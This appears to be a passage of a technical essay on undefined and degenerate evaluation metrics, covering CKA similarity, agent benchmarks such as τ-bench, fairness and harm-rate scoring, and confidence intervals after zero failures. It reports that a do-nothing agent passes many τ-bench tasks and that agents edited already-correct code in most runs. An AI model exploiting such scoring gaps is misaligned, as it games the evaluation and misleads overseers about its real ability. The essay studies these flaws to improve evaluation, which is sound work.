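In Murphy and colleagues' test with random matrices, debiased CKA stayed near 0 at every width. In Tang and colleagues' test, it fell from 0.976 to 0.001. On the brain data, debiased CKA was near 0 for random and shuffled responses and slightly positive for the real scans. It also recovered the known pattern that early visual areas resemble a network's lower layers and later areas resemble its upper ones. The magnetic recordings showed no similarity to the networks, but Murphy and colleagues think better preprocessing or more data might change that.

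The estimator needs at least four inputs because of the factor m − 3. Murphy and colleagues' appendix gives another version of the centring step that needs only three. With exactly three inputs, however, every entry it produces is 0, so the score is still 0/0. If rounding leaves tiny errors in place of these zeros, the software will divide one error by another and return an arbitrary number without a warning.

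With four inputs, the score is defined but hardly informative. Shi and colleagues show that when one network's inputs are shuffled, debiased CKA averages exactly 0 and its square averages 2/(m(m − 3)). The table gives the square root of that second average, which is the typical size of a chance score. The middle column shows ordinary CKA for two sets of 4,096 random features, calculated with the approximation above.

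| Inputs | Ordinary CKA, random features | Typical size of debiased CKA by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.007 |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| 25,000 | 0.14 | 0.00006 |

Debiasing removes the average error, but a single score computed from four inputs can still be 0.7 by chance. With 200 inputs, chance has almost no effect on the score.

The correction also creates a new undefined case. Suppose a network has a separate unit for each input that activates only for that input. Every off-diagonal entry of K is 0, and the estimator removes the diagonal, so debiased CKA is 0/0. Ordinary CKA between two such networks is 1. Very wide random networks come close to this case, so how to score them depends on what the researcher means by similarity.

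### When the neurons are a sample too

The debiased estimator treats the recorded units as the whole network, but an electrode array in a brain records only a small fraction of the neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the debiased score is then too low. The denominator compares each population with itself, so it includes pairs in which a neuron is compared with itself, and these pairs make the denominator too large. The numerator has no such pairs because it compares neurons from different populations.

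If an experiment records Q neurons from each of two populations with dimension γ (measured by the participation ratio with unlimited data), the debiased score is roughly the true CKA divided by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. Adding more inputs does not bring the score closer to the true CKA. Chun and colleagues simulated two perfectly aligned populations with a dimension of 300. With 200 neurons from each, the expected score is 1/2.495, or about 0.40 instead of 1. With 20 neurons from each, it would be about 0.06.

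The paper's own estimator leaves out pairs of a neuron with itself, and in the simulation it recovered a score close to 1 even with few neurons. It needs at least two neurons from each population, because a single neuron can't be paired with another and the score is 0/0 again. This correction is unnecessary when comparing two artificial networks with every unit recorded, unless the units are treated as a sample from a larger population.

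In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) also treat neurons as samples, which leads them to the opposite conclusion from Murphy and colleagues about random data. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 random units in each network, ordinary CKA is about 0.5. Murphy and colleagues consider this too high because the activations are unrelated, so the score should be 0. Xiong and colleagues' reasoning implies that it is too low. In both of the populations the units are sampled from, every input is equally far from every other, so the two populations arrange the inputs identically and the true value is 1.

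Murphy and colleagues want to know whether the recorded responses match input by input, and 0 is the useful answer to that question. A neuroscientist who regards the recorded cells as a random sample cares more about how the inputs are arranged in the whole population. A paper that reports a corrected CKA should say whether it is estimating similarity between the recorded responses or between the whole populations.

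Xiong and colleagues also prove that no estimator of CKA from sampled neurons is unbiased in every case. In their proof, all neurons in the first population respond to inputs in the same way, A. In the second population, a share p respond in way A and the rest respond in an unrelated way. The true CKA is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1). The only information the sample gives about p is how many neurons respond in way A, so the average result of any estimator is a polynomial in p. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so the two cannot be equal across any range of p. For example, suppose p is 0.5 and an experiment samples one neuron from the second population, with plenty of inputs. Ordinary CKA is then 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 0.5, while the true CKA is 0.71.

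They study a distance that avoids the division. If ⟨K, L⟩ is the numerator of the CKA formula, averaged over unlimited inputs and neurons, the squared distance is ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩, which has an unbiased estimator. Because there is no denominator, constant activations don't break the formula. Two networks that ignore their inputs are at distance 0, so they are treated as identical, as two empty sets are by some overlap scores. The estimator still needs four inputs and two neurons per network.

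The distance also depends on scale. Doubling every activation multiplies K by four, so the squared distance between a network and its doubled copy is 9⟨K, K⟩, although their CKA is 1. Xiong and colleagues say some researchers may dislike this, and do not argue that the distance is better than CKA in general. In their tests on brain recordings and networks, the distance ranked pairs by similarity more reliably than CKA when data were scarce. They advise using about as many inputs as neurons, because increasing only one of them eventually stops reducing the error.

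### Baselines for a reported similarity

A CKA of 0.8 could come from similar networks or from too few inputs, and comparing it with a baseline can show which. The most useful baseline keeps both sets of activations and shuffles the order of the inputs in one. This preserves the number of inputs, the width, the inactive units and any duplicate units.

A baseline computed from random numbers of the same shape preserves only the number of inputs and the width, so it can be far too high. Suppose a researcher compares two layers on 200 inputs, and each layer has 4,096 units but a participation ratio of 20. The shuffled average is 20/199, or 0.10, while random numbers would score 0.95. A real similarity of 0.6 would seem insignificant against the random-number baseline, even though it is well above the shuffled average.

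Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use shuffling to calibrate scores. They shuffle the inputs many times (200 in their simulations) and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A measured score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. For example, a CKA of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.20. With two inputs, s and τ are both 1, so the calibrated score is 0/0. An undefined score is correct here because two inputs contain no evidence. With three inputs there are only six orders, so even the best result has about a one-in-six probability of arising by chance.

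Some researchers already report such a control. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs, using 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units. At those sizes, even ordinary CKA between random features would be below 0.08.

The choice of baseline can change a scientific conclusion. Earlier work had found that vision and language models become more alike as they grow more capable. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of such models on 1,024 captioned images and took the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. A maximum over more layers is higher by chance, so they recalculated the maximum after every shuffle. With this baseline, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours.

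With m inputs, the neighbour measure has a chance level of 10/(m − 1), or about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs, regardless of width. The measure is still degenerate with 11 inputs, because every input is then a neighbour of every other and all networks score 1.

Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about CKA. They found that the threshold for a maximum over layers depends on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest score. In some model families, that chance level grows with model size at least as fast as the score, so subtracting it can erase or reverse a trend. For LLaMA-1, calibration changed the score's correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. The test included only three LLaMA-1 sizes, too few to establish a trend, but calibration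 changed the trends in debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in every family. It is therefore still unclear whether large models converge in this broader sense, and fixing the layers in advance or using debiased CKA seems safer than calibrating a maximum.

A score well above the shuffled baseline shows that two networks respond to the inputs in related ways, but not why. Tang and colleagues used 200 questions to calculate debiased CKA for seven language models, none derived from another. The scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, compared with about 0.007 typically expected by chance. With all the weights randomized, the average was still 0.46, so much of the similarity does not depend on training. A score can show that one model copies another only if it exceeds the scores between unrelated trained models. Debiased CKA often fails this test. For example, one small Qwen3 model scored 0.685 with an unrelated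 model and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version.

A low similarity score can also reflect a real difference between networks. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, varied the amount and quality of the training data, then compared networks with a measure based on nearest neighbours. Networks trained on cleaner data were more alike. Similarity was lowest when there was about as much training data as a network could fit exactly. In their simplest model, with equal amounts of signal and noise, the correlation between two networks' learned weights is 0.17 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many and 0.80 with five times as many. Testing on more inputs would measure this dip more precisely but would not remove it.

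Baselines show how a measure behaves when there is no similarity to find, but researchers also need cases in which they know which networks should be similar. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark of such cases for 24 measures, including CKA, RSA and two versions of CCA. One test trains some networks on correct labels and others on random labels, then checks whether a measure rates networks within a group as more alike than networks from different groups. The tests on graph data use 1,000 or 10,000 inputs, so they provide little evidence about very small samples. Repeating them with 200, 50 and 10 inputs would show when each measure stops distinguishing the groups.

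## When empty outputs count as safe or successful

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by changing a booking. Evaluators often judge an agent by comparing the final state of a database with a reference state. If the agent should have refused the request, the reference state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing passes. Similarly, a blank mask gets a perfect score on a healthy scan if the metric gives two empty masks a score of 1.

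### The agent that does nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a task in which a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and deny the request.

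The scoring program checks that the database is in the expected state and, for some tasks, that the agent's replies contain required text. For the refund task, the database should be unchanged and no text is required, so an agent that ends the conversation without replying to the customer passes.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. On the 62% of airline tasks that require some action, its pass rate could be anywhere from 0%, if it passed only tasks where doing nothing is enough, to 56% (35/62), if it passed none of those.

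τ-bench also reports a stricter measure, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, which can make the silent agent look even better by comparison. If an agent has a 70% chance of passing each attempt at any task, independently of the others, it scores 0.7⁴ = 0.24 at four attempts. The silent agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 0.38 for any k.

Zhu and colleagues say that τ-bench overestimates performance by 38%. The error is smaller for most agents, because an agent that checks the ticket and then declines deserves to pass.

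Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes three checks that bear on this problem:

- The reference text should be complex enough that an agent cannot match it by guessing.
- The reference state should be complex enough that an agent cannot reach it by a trivial change.
- The benchmark's report should include the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

Of the ten benchmarks assessed, only GAIA passed the third check, because its report includes results from a search engine. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the judge model accepted an empty reply as correct when the reference answer was "N/A".

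The first two checks are hard to apply to a refusal, because the correct final state is always the unchanged database. The evaluator could instead require evidence of the decision, such as the agent opening the booking and telling the customer why it could not give a refund. Deleting these tasks would remove the unearned credit, but the benchmark would no longer test whether agents refuse when they should. Reporting scores on refusals and changes separately keeps that test and reveals the silent agent.

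### What later versions changed

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, leaving out those with faults such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions and dates in the past. The listed faults do not include an unchanged database. The silent agent passed 19 of the original 50 tasks, so depending on which 24 were removed, it could now pass anywhere from none to 19 of the remaining 26 (73%).

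Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, has also corrected its airline, retail and telecom tasks in *𝜏³-Bench*, which Barres, one of the developers, dates to March 2026. The corrections remove incorrect expected actions, resolve ambiguities and tighten the scoring criteria. The announcement credits outside audits, especially one from Amazon, for many of these fixes, but Sierra does not report a score for an agent that does nothing.

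Correcting some answer keys could raise the silent agent's score. According to Princeton HAL, some keys required flight cancellations that the policy forbids. If a maintainer corrects such a key, the expected state becomes the unchanged database, and the silent agent passes one more task.

Other agent benchmarks avoid the problem because every task requires the agent to produce something. *Veritas* (2026) reports a check in which an agent that did nothing failed all 72 tasks, drawn from TB-Science and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line. The check left out another 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, mostly because their reference solutions failed the tasks' own tests or produced no verdict.

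A do-nothing check catches only the most basic fault in a scoring program. In the same study, Terminal-Bench's official tests accepted 44 of 133 variants derived from the reference solutions, and only 15 of these had the same effect as the original solution.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) treats the silent agent's passes as one of several errors whose effects multiply. Caban multiplies three factors between 0 and 1, for the validity of the tasks, the simulated user and the scoring. If they are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, at most 42% of the score's validity remains. Caban could not estimate the scoring factor for any of the four benchmarks considered. Three of them use a single fixed rule, so there is no second rater and the reliability of the scoring is undefined.

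Without that factor, the model still gives an upper limit, the product of the other two, because no factor can exceed 1. Setting the missing factor to 1 gives the same limit, but that 1 isn't evidence of good scoring. A fixed rule gives the same result every time it scores the same output, and τ-bench's rule passes the silent agent every time. Caban presents the model as a heuristic that assumes independent errors. That assumption is doubtful here because Zhu and colleagues treat the τ-bench fault as a flaw in both the tasks and the scoring, so multiplying the factors would count it twice.

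### Crashed runs and empty patches

An agent may also produce no output because its software failed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Agents Fail* using four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and decide when a run ends. They call a run clean if it ends normally and leaves a result the evaluator can score, even if the result is wrong.

A benchmark's official scorer can give credit to a run that ended abnormally. Zhang and colleagues rescored 72 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, counting such runs as zero. Scores fell in 35 combinations and stayed the same in 37. On 45 coding tasks with the model MiniMax M3, the DeepAgents harness fell from 31.1 to 25.6, which put it behind Codex CLI, which stayed at 30.6. The overall ranking of the four harnesses did not change.

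Which score is better depends on the use. A programmer can still use a correct patch from a run that later timed out, but a company that runs agents unattended may need every run to finish properly.

Leaving out the failed runs can change a score far more. On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents choose skills and produce files, MiniMax M3 with Codex CLI averaged 36.4, the lowest score among the model's four harnesses. Only about a third of its runs were clean, and those averaged about 95, higher than the model's official score with any other harness.

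A run can also finish cleanly without accomplishing much. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day office work, Kimi K2.7 with the harness Pi CLI completed 99% of its runs cleanly but scored 11.9. With OpenCode, it completed 88% cleanly and scored 70.4. In 40.5% of the Pi runs, at least one response contained no action or text, even though the model's reasoning included a plan to act. These empty responses alone do not explain the low score, because the runs that had them scored less than 1.3 points below those that didn't.

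Zhang and colleagues also report the number of empty responses per affected run. Two harnesses had no affected runs, so their ratio is 0/0, and the table shows a dash instead of a zero.

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 software bugs to fix, with five runs per bug. The first two columns of results in the table are Mehta's, and the third is the second divided by the first.

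| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Fixed, among submitted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% |

If the evaluator leaves out runs without a patch, Gemini moves from second place to first. On five bugs, Gemini submitted nothing in any run, and a detector for repeated commands flagged all five. In one case that Mehta examines, every run reached the 250-step limit while repeating the same search commands. Mehta describes Gemini as failing honestly, by abstaining, but these failures seem less deliberate. Counting these runs as failures seems right, since the bugs were real and an agent stuck in a loop has not decided to abstain.

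An empty patch is correct when there is nothing to fix. To test whether agents would submit one, Mehta applied the correct fix before each run but still gave the agent the original bug report. Each model had 50 runs and edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of them. GPT-5 did best, submitting an empty patch in 40% of its runs. Mehta put runs that ended without a decision in a separate category, so timeouts did not count as successes.

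An agent that outputs nothing would get a perfect score on this test, so the score has to be interpreted alongside the share of real bugs fixed. Mehta recommends reporting both.

### Bias and factuality scores with nothing to count

BBQ is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, and "unknown" is always one of the options. Some questions are ambiguous, so "unknown" is the right answer. For others, the passage contains enough information to choose a person. Let k be the number of answers other than "unknown", and b the number of these that match a stereotype. The bias score for questions with enough information is

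s = 2b/k − 1

It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the answers lean neither way. For ambiguous questions, the score is (1 − accuracy) · s, with s calculated from the answers to those questions. A model that always answers "unknown" has k = 0, so s is 0/0 in both cases.

For ambiguous questions, algebra removes the problem. If there are N questions, every answer other than "unknown" is wrong, so 1 − accuracy is k/N. The score becomes

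(k/N) · (2b/k − 1) = (2b − k)/N

This score is 0 when k is 0 and approaches 0 as k shrinks, so it has a natural value at k = 0, unlike the Dice score of two empty sets. That value is also sensible, because a model that never chose a person did not favour either group.

This cancellation can't happen for questions with enough information. A model that always answers "unknown" gets every one of them wrong, and its answers give no evidence of which way it would lean. If the software returns 0, a reader may think the model is accurate and unbiased. If the model names a person in just one of 1,000 answers, its score jumps to 1 or −1. Reporting k and the accuracy beside the bias score would reveal both problems.

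Measures of factual precision have the same weakness. FActScore splits an answer, such as a short biography, into separate claims and calculates

supported claims / all claims

Faithfulness, a common score for systems that answer from retrieved documents, is the fraction of an answer's claims that those documents support. An answer with no claims gives 0/0. FActScore, which also measures the fraction of supported claims, is defined as an average over only the prompts that a model answers, so it excludes refusals.

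Suppose a model writes biographies of 50 famous people and 50 obscure people, with a precision of 0.9 for the famous people and 0.5 for the obscure ones. Its average precision is 0.70. A more cautious version writes the same biographies of the famous people and declines to write the others. Its average is 0.90 if the evaluator excludes the refusals, 0.45 if they count as 0, and 0.95 if they count as 1.

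Counts are easier to interpret. If each biography contains 20 claims, the first version produces 1,400 supported claims and 600 unsupported ones, and the cautious version produces 900 supported and 100 unsupported. Whether giving up 500 true claims to avoid 500 false ones is worthwhile depends on the use. Both counts are defined even for a model that declines every request.

When a model answers questions from retrieved documents, declining to answer is correct if the documents do not contain the answer and a failure if they do. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator can sort the questions before scoring by whether the documents contain the answer, then report the rate of correct refusals on the questions where they do not.

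### Fairness measures in small groups

A fairness measure usually compares an error rate between two groups, so it is undefined if the rate is undefined in either group. Briscoe and colleagues also counted the undefined cases of fairness measures such as treatment equality. In a group of n people, the number of possible combinations of true and false positives and negatives grows with the cube of n, while the number of undefined ones grows more slowly. The table shows their counts as shares.

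| Quantity compared between groups | Undefined in a group with | Growth of undefined cases | Share, 10 people | Share, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal benefit, (FP − FN)/n | never undefined | none | 0% | 0% |
| Recall | no actual positives | n | 3.8% | 0.06% |
| False positive rate | no actual negatives | n | 3.8% | 0.06% |
| Precision | no predicted positives | n | 3.8% | 0.06% |
| Treatment equality, FN/FP | no false positives | n² | 23% | 2.9% |

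Treatment equality subtracts one group's ratio of false negatives to false positives from the other's, so it is undefined when either group has no false positives. For two groups of ten, Briscoe and colleagues add up each group's undefined cases and get 131. This undercounts the undefined pairs, because each undefined case in one group can occur with any of the 286 cases in the other. The correct count is 33,396 of 81,796 pairs, or 41%.

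In real data, the risk can be much higher than the shares in the table. If 10% of people are actual positives, a random group of ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing none, while a group of 100 has about a 0.003% chance. An audit that leaves out undefined scores will therefore drop its smallest groups most often, and the largest gap it reports may reflect only the large groups.

Adding a tiny smoothing term to every count hides missing data. With a term of 10⁻¹⁰, a group with no positives gets a recall of 10⁻¹⁰ / (2 · 10⁻¹⁰) = 0.5 without a warning. Briscoe and colleagues used this constant and found that measured recall became less accurate as groups grew from one person to about eight, which they attribute to the constant. This is probably because 0.5 is often closer to the true recall than the 0 or 1 that a single positive produces.

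Their own remedy adjusts the group's counts of true and false positives and negatives. To each count, it adds λ times that outcome's share among everyone outside the group, with λ between 5 and 20. In tests on criminal-risk and income data, this reduced the average squared error for all 15 measures they tried.

When used to detect bias, however, smoothing can assume the equality being tested. If a group has no positives, its smoothed recall equals that of everyone else, so the gap is 0. Suppose a group of ten has two positives and the model misses both, while 25% of other people are positives and the model finds 80% of those. With λ = 10, the group's recall rises from 0 to 2/4.5, or 0.44, and the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.36. The smoothed recall may be a better estimate than one based on two people, but an auditor should report that it relies partly on data from outside the group.

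Briscoe and colleagues also propose testing whether a small group's score is unusual by calculating the probability that a group of that size would score as low or lower if it had the same rates as a reference group. For recall, their formula adds up the cases with one or more positives and leaves out the case with none. For a group of ten with a 10% positive rate, the probabilities add up to 0.65, so even perfect recall is only at the 65th percentile. Dividing by 0.65 corrects this.

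Marginal benefit avoids undefined scores because it divides by the number of people. But false positives and false negatives can cancel, so a group with one of each gets 0, the same as a group with no errors.

A model that makes no positive predictions can also look fair. Equalised odds, a common fairness standard, requires groups to have the same recall and the same false positive rate. If a hiring model selects nobody, both rates are 0 in any group where they are defined, so the model meets the standard. Disparate impact divides one group's selection rate by another's, which gives 0/0 for the same model. The undefined result is more informative here because an auditor can tell from it that there were no selections to compare.

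### Blank outputs in a harm rate

Suppose an evaluator measures a system's harm rate with 100 harmful requests. The system refuses 60, answers 10 harmfully and returns nothing for the other 30.

| Treatment of the 30 blank outputs | Calculation | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 10/100 | 10% |
| Leave them out | 10/70 | 14% |
| Count them all as failures | 40/100 | 40% |

How the evaluator treats blanks can change which system looks safer. Suppose a second system answers 12 of the 100 requests harmfully and never returns a blank. It looks worse than the first system if blanks count as safe, but better if they are left out. The 40% is an upper limit because it assumes that every blank would have been harmful.

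A scoring program may treat an unreadable verdict the same way as a blank output, but the two are different. A verdict is unreadable when the program cannot find a label in the judge model's reply. The system did give an answer, and it may have been harmful. If 20 of the 30 cases are blank outputs and the other ten are answers with unreadable verdicts, between 10% and 20% of requests received a harmful answer. People can find the exact share by reading the ten answers. Counting an unreadable verdict as "safe" lets a fault in the judge improve the system's score.

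Someone who counts blanks as safe can reply that a blank output does no harm in that instance because it gives the user nothing dangerous. The 10% figure is correct as a measure of harmful answers in the test. *WorkBench* (2024), a benchmark of agents in a simulated office, draws a similar distinction. An agent that cancels the wrong meeting causes an unwanted side effect, while one that searches the wrong date and cancels nothing does not. Both are errors, so the second agent still gets no credit for completing the task.

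People usually read a harm rate as a prediction of how a system will behave, and a blank output is poor evidence for that. In *WorkBench*, some agents took no action only because they left out a keyword that the software needed. If a developer fixed the format, those agents' actions would go through and might cause harm.

The same applies to the 30 blanks. Suppose a developer repairs the fault that caused them, and the system then answers those requests harmfully as often as it did the other 70. The measured harm rate rises from 10% to 14%, although the model has not changed. Counting blanks as safe therefore makes the repair look like a loss of safety, and it gives a system that returns only blanks a harm rate of 0%.

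Leaving out the blanks assumes that they resemble the other responses, which may also be wrong. Refusals are usually short and detailed harmful answers are often long, so a time limit is more likely to cut off the harmful answers. If 20 of the 30 blanks would have been harmful answers, the true rate is 30%, about twice the 14% calculated without them.

Whether a blank output should count as safe also depends on its cause. If a content filter removed a harmful answer and users will have the same filter, it is fair to count the blank as safe for the whole system, but it is not evidence that the model would be safe without the filter. A blank caused by a crash or a timeout is not evidence about the safety of either the system or the model.

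An empty reply can also be harmful. In the psychosis study by Reese and colleagues, a blank reply would score well for not validating delusions but badly for not suggesting professional help.

The most useful response to a blank is to rerun the request and record why it failed. Suppose the evaluator reruns the 30 blank requests, and 25 now produce an answer or a refusal, including four harmful answers. There are now 14 harmful answers and five blanks, so the harm rate is between 14% and 19%, compared with 10% to 40% before the rerun.

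## What zero failures, a single item or a single model can show

Suppose a tester sends a system 100 harmful requests, reads every answer and finds none of them harmful. The harm rate is 0/100, which is a well-defined 0%, but its error bar is misleading. Evaluators usually calculate the standard error of a rate p̂ measured on n tests as

√(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

When a system passes all 100 tests, its estimated failure rate p̂ is 0 and the standard error is √(0 · 1 / 100) = 0. Reporting the result as 0% ± 0 implies that the system can never fail, but a system that gives harmful answers to 1% of requests like those tested has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing all 100 tests.

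The formula uses the variation among the 100 answers to estimate how far off the rate might be, and these answers did not vary. It does little better after one failure, when the usual 95% interval (the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.95% to 2.95%. The interval also includes impossible negative rates after two or three failures in 100 tests.

### The rule of three

A better approach is to ask which failure rates could plausibly have produced the result. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

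(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With zero failures in 100 tests, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 2.95%. For n tests, the limit p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

This limit is one-sided because it only rules out rates that are too high. The two-sided exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval allows 2.5% for error in each direction, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 and the limit for 100 tests rises to 3.6%. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate. After zero failures, it includes every p with p ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), which simplifies to p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 3.7% for 100 tests.

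| Tests, all passed | Rule of three | One-sided exact | Two-sided exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 100% | 95% | 97.5% | 79% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 31% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.38% |

A one-sided limit suits a claim that a failure rate is at most some value, as long as the evaluator reports it as one-sided. With 100 or more tests, these limits differ from each other much less than they differ from zero. With a single test, the Wilson limit of 79% is too low to be safe, because a system that fails 85% of the time would pass one test 15% of the time.

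### Tests that are not independent

All these limits assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the 100 tests are ten answers to each of ten prompts, and the system answers each prompt much the same way every time. The tester then has little more than ten independent results, so the one-sided limit is closer to 26% than to 3%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. Repeating a question reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, six answers per question cut the variance of the average by 5/9, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

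Different questions can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller corrected the standard error for this clustering by adding, for each pair of questions on the same passage, the product of their scores' deviations from the mean. For an Anthropic model, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. In a safety test with clustering that strong, 100 tests would give about as much information as 11 independent ones, and zero failures would give a one-sided upper limit of about 24% on the failure rate.

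This correction doesn't work when no test fails, because every deviation from the mean is then zero, and so is the clustered standard error. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a Wilson interval that adjusts for clusters. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the framework's reference page, the interval uses the unadjusted number of tests when the rate is exactly 0 or 1. For ten prompts with ten answers each, its upper limit after zero failures would therefore be at most 5%, compared with 28% for ten independent tests. An evaluator who expects answers to the same prompt to be alike should count prompts instead of answers.

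### The dispute over normal approximations

Miller recommends reporting a standard error, based on the central limit theorem, beside every score. The theorem implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Miller applies it to any test with "a large number of questions". Anthropic, where Miller works, describes the theorem's conditions as "fairly mild".

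Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many current tests are too small for confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem. AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, has 15 problems, and some categories of FrontierMath have fewer than three. On a real 20-question test of tool use, the intervals extended beyond 100% for some models and had zero width for others.

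They measured the problem with simulated tests whose true success rates they knew. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. For each set they checked whether the interval contained the true rate. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Resampling 100 passes can only produce 100 passes, so these intervals also have no width when there are no failures. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while exact intervals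 were wider than necessary.

Tests with every answer right or every answer wrong explain much of the shortfall. When true rates are spread evenly, every number of correct answers from 0 to N is equally likely, so 2/(N + 1) of the simulated tests end with a perfect score or a score of zero. This share is half with three questions, 18% with ten and 2% with 100. In each of these tests, the usual interval is a single point and misses the true rate, so at 100 questions they account for 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses.

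Safety tests are harder than this simulation because their failure rates are usually near zero. The table shows how often each 95% interval would contain the true failure rate if that rate were 1% and there were 100 independent tests.

| Interval | Contains the true rate |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 63% |
| Wilson | 92% |
| Two-sided exact | 98% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals to exact ones because Wilson intervals are narrower and still have about the right coverage on average. For a claim that failures are rare, the exact interval seems the better choice, since its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true failure rate.

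Their Bayesian interval can also exclude a failure rate of zero when no failures were observed. Their sample code cuts 2.5% from each end of the distribution, so after 0 failures in 100 tests it returns an interval of 0.03% to 3.6%. A highest-density interval, which they test as an alternative, would run from 0 to 2.9%.

The choice of interval matters less when the pass rate is far from 0% and 100%. HumanEval, a coding test that Miller uses as an example, has 164 problems. If a model solves 137 of them, the usual interval is 77.9% to 89.2%, and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works for large tests, but they argue that it is hard to know in advance how large a test must be, and that the better intervals take almost no computation. This is a convincing reason to use the better intervals for pass rates, although Miller's advice on clusters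 still applies.

Both of Miller's main ways of comparing two models can also fail. If both models pass all 100 tests, the difference and its standard error are both 0, so the test statistic, which is their ratio, is 0/0. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives limits of ±3.7 points around the difference of 0.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference in their scores on each question. A second formula gives the same result from each model's standard error and the correlation between their scores. If one model passes every question, this correlation is 0/0 and a program that uses the second formula returns NaN, but the first method still works.

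### What software reports for one test or none

The general formula for the standard error, which also covers scores between 0 and 1, starts from the sample variance:

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. With a single item, its score equals the average and n − 1 is 0, so the variance is 0/0. Miller gives the shorter formula for pass rates as a special case of this one, but the two differ because the shorter one divides by n instead of n − 1. The difference is about 0.5% at 100 items. With one item, the shorter formula gives a standard error of 0 instead of an undefined one.

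The widely used lm-evaluation-harness avoids both answers: its *lm_eval.scorers* code returns "N/A" for the standard error when there is only one value. This check also matters for scores other than means, because the harness estimates their standard errors with a bootstrap. According to a comment in the harness's *Metrics* code, the bootstrap estimate is slightly too small, but this should not matter because samples are usually large. For a mean, the estimate is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.995 for 100 items, 0.71 for two and 0 for one. Without the check, a bootstrap on one item would therefore give a standard error of zero, which implies perfect precision.

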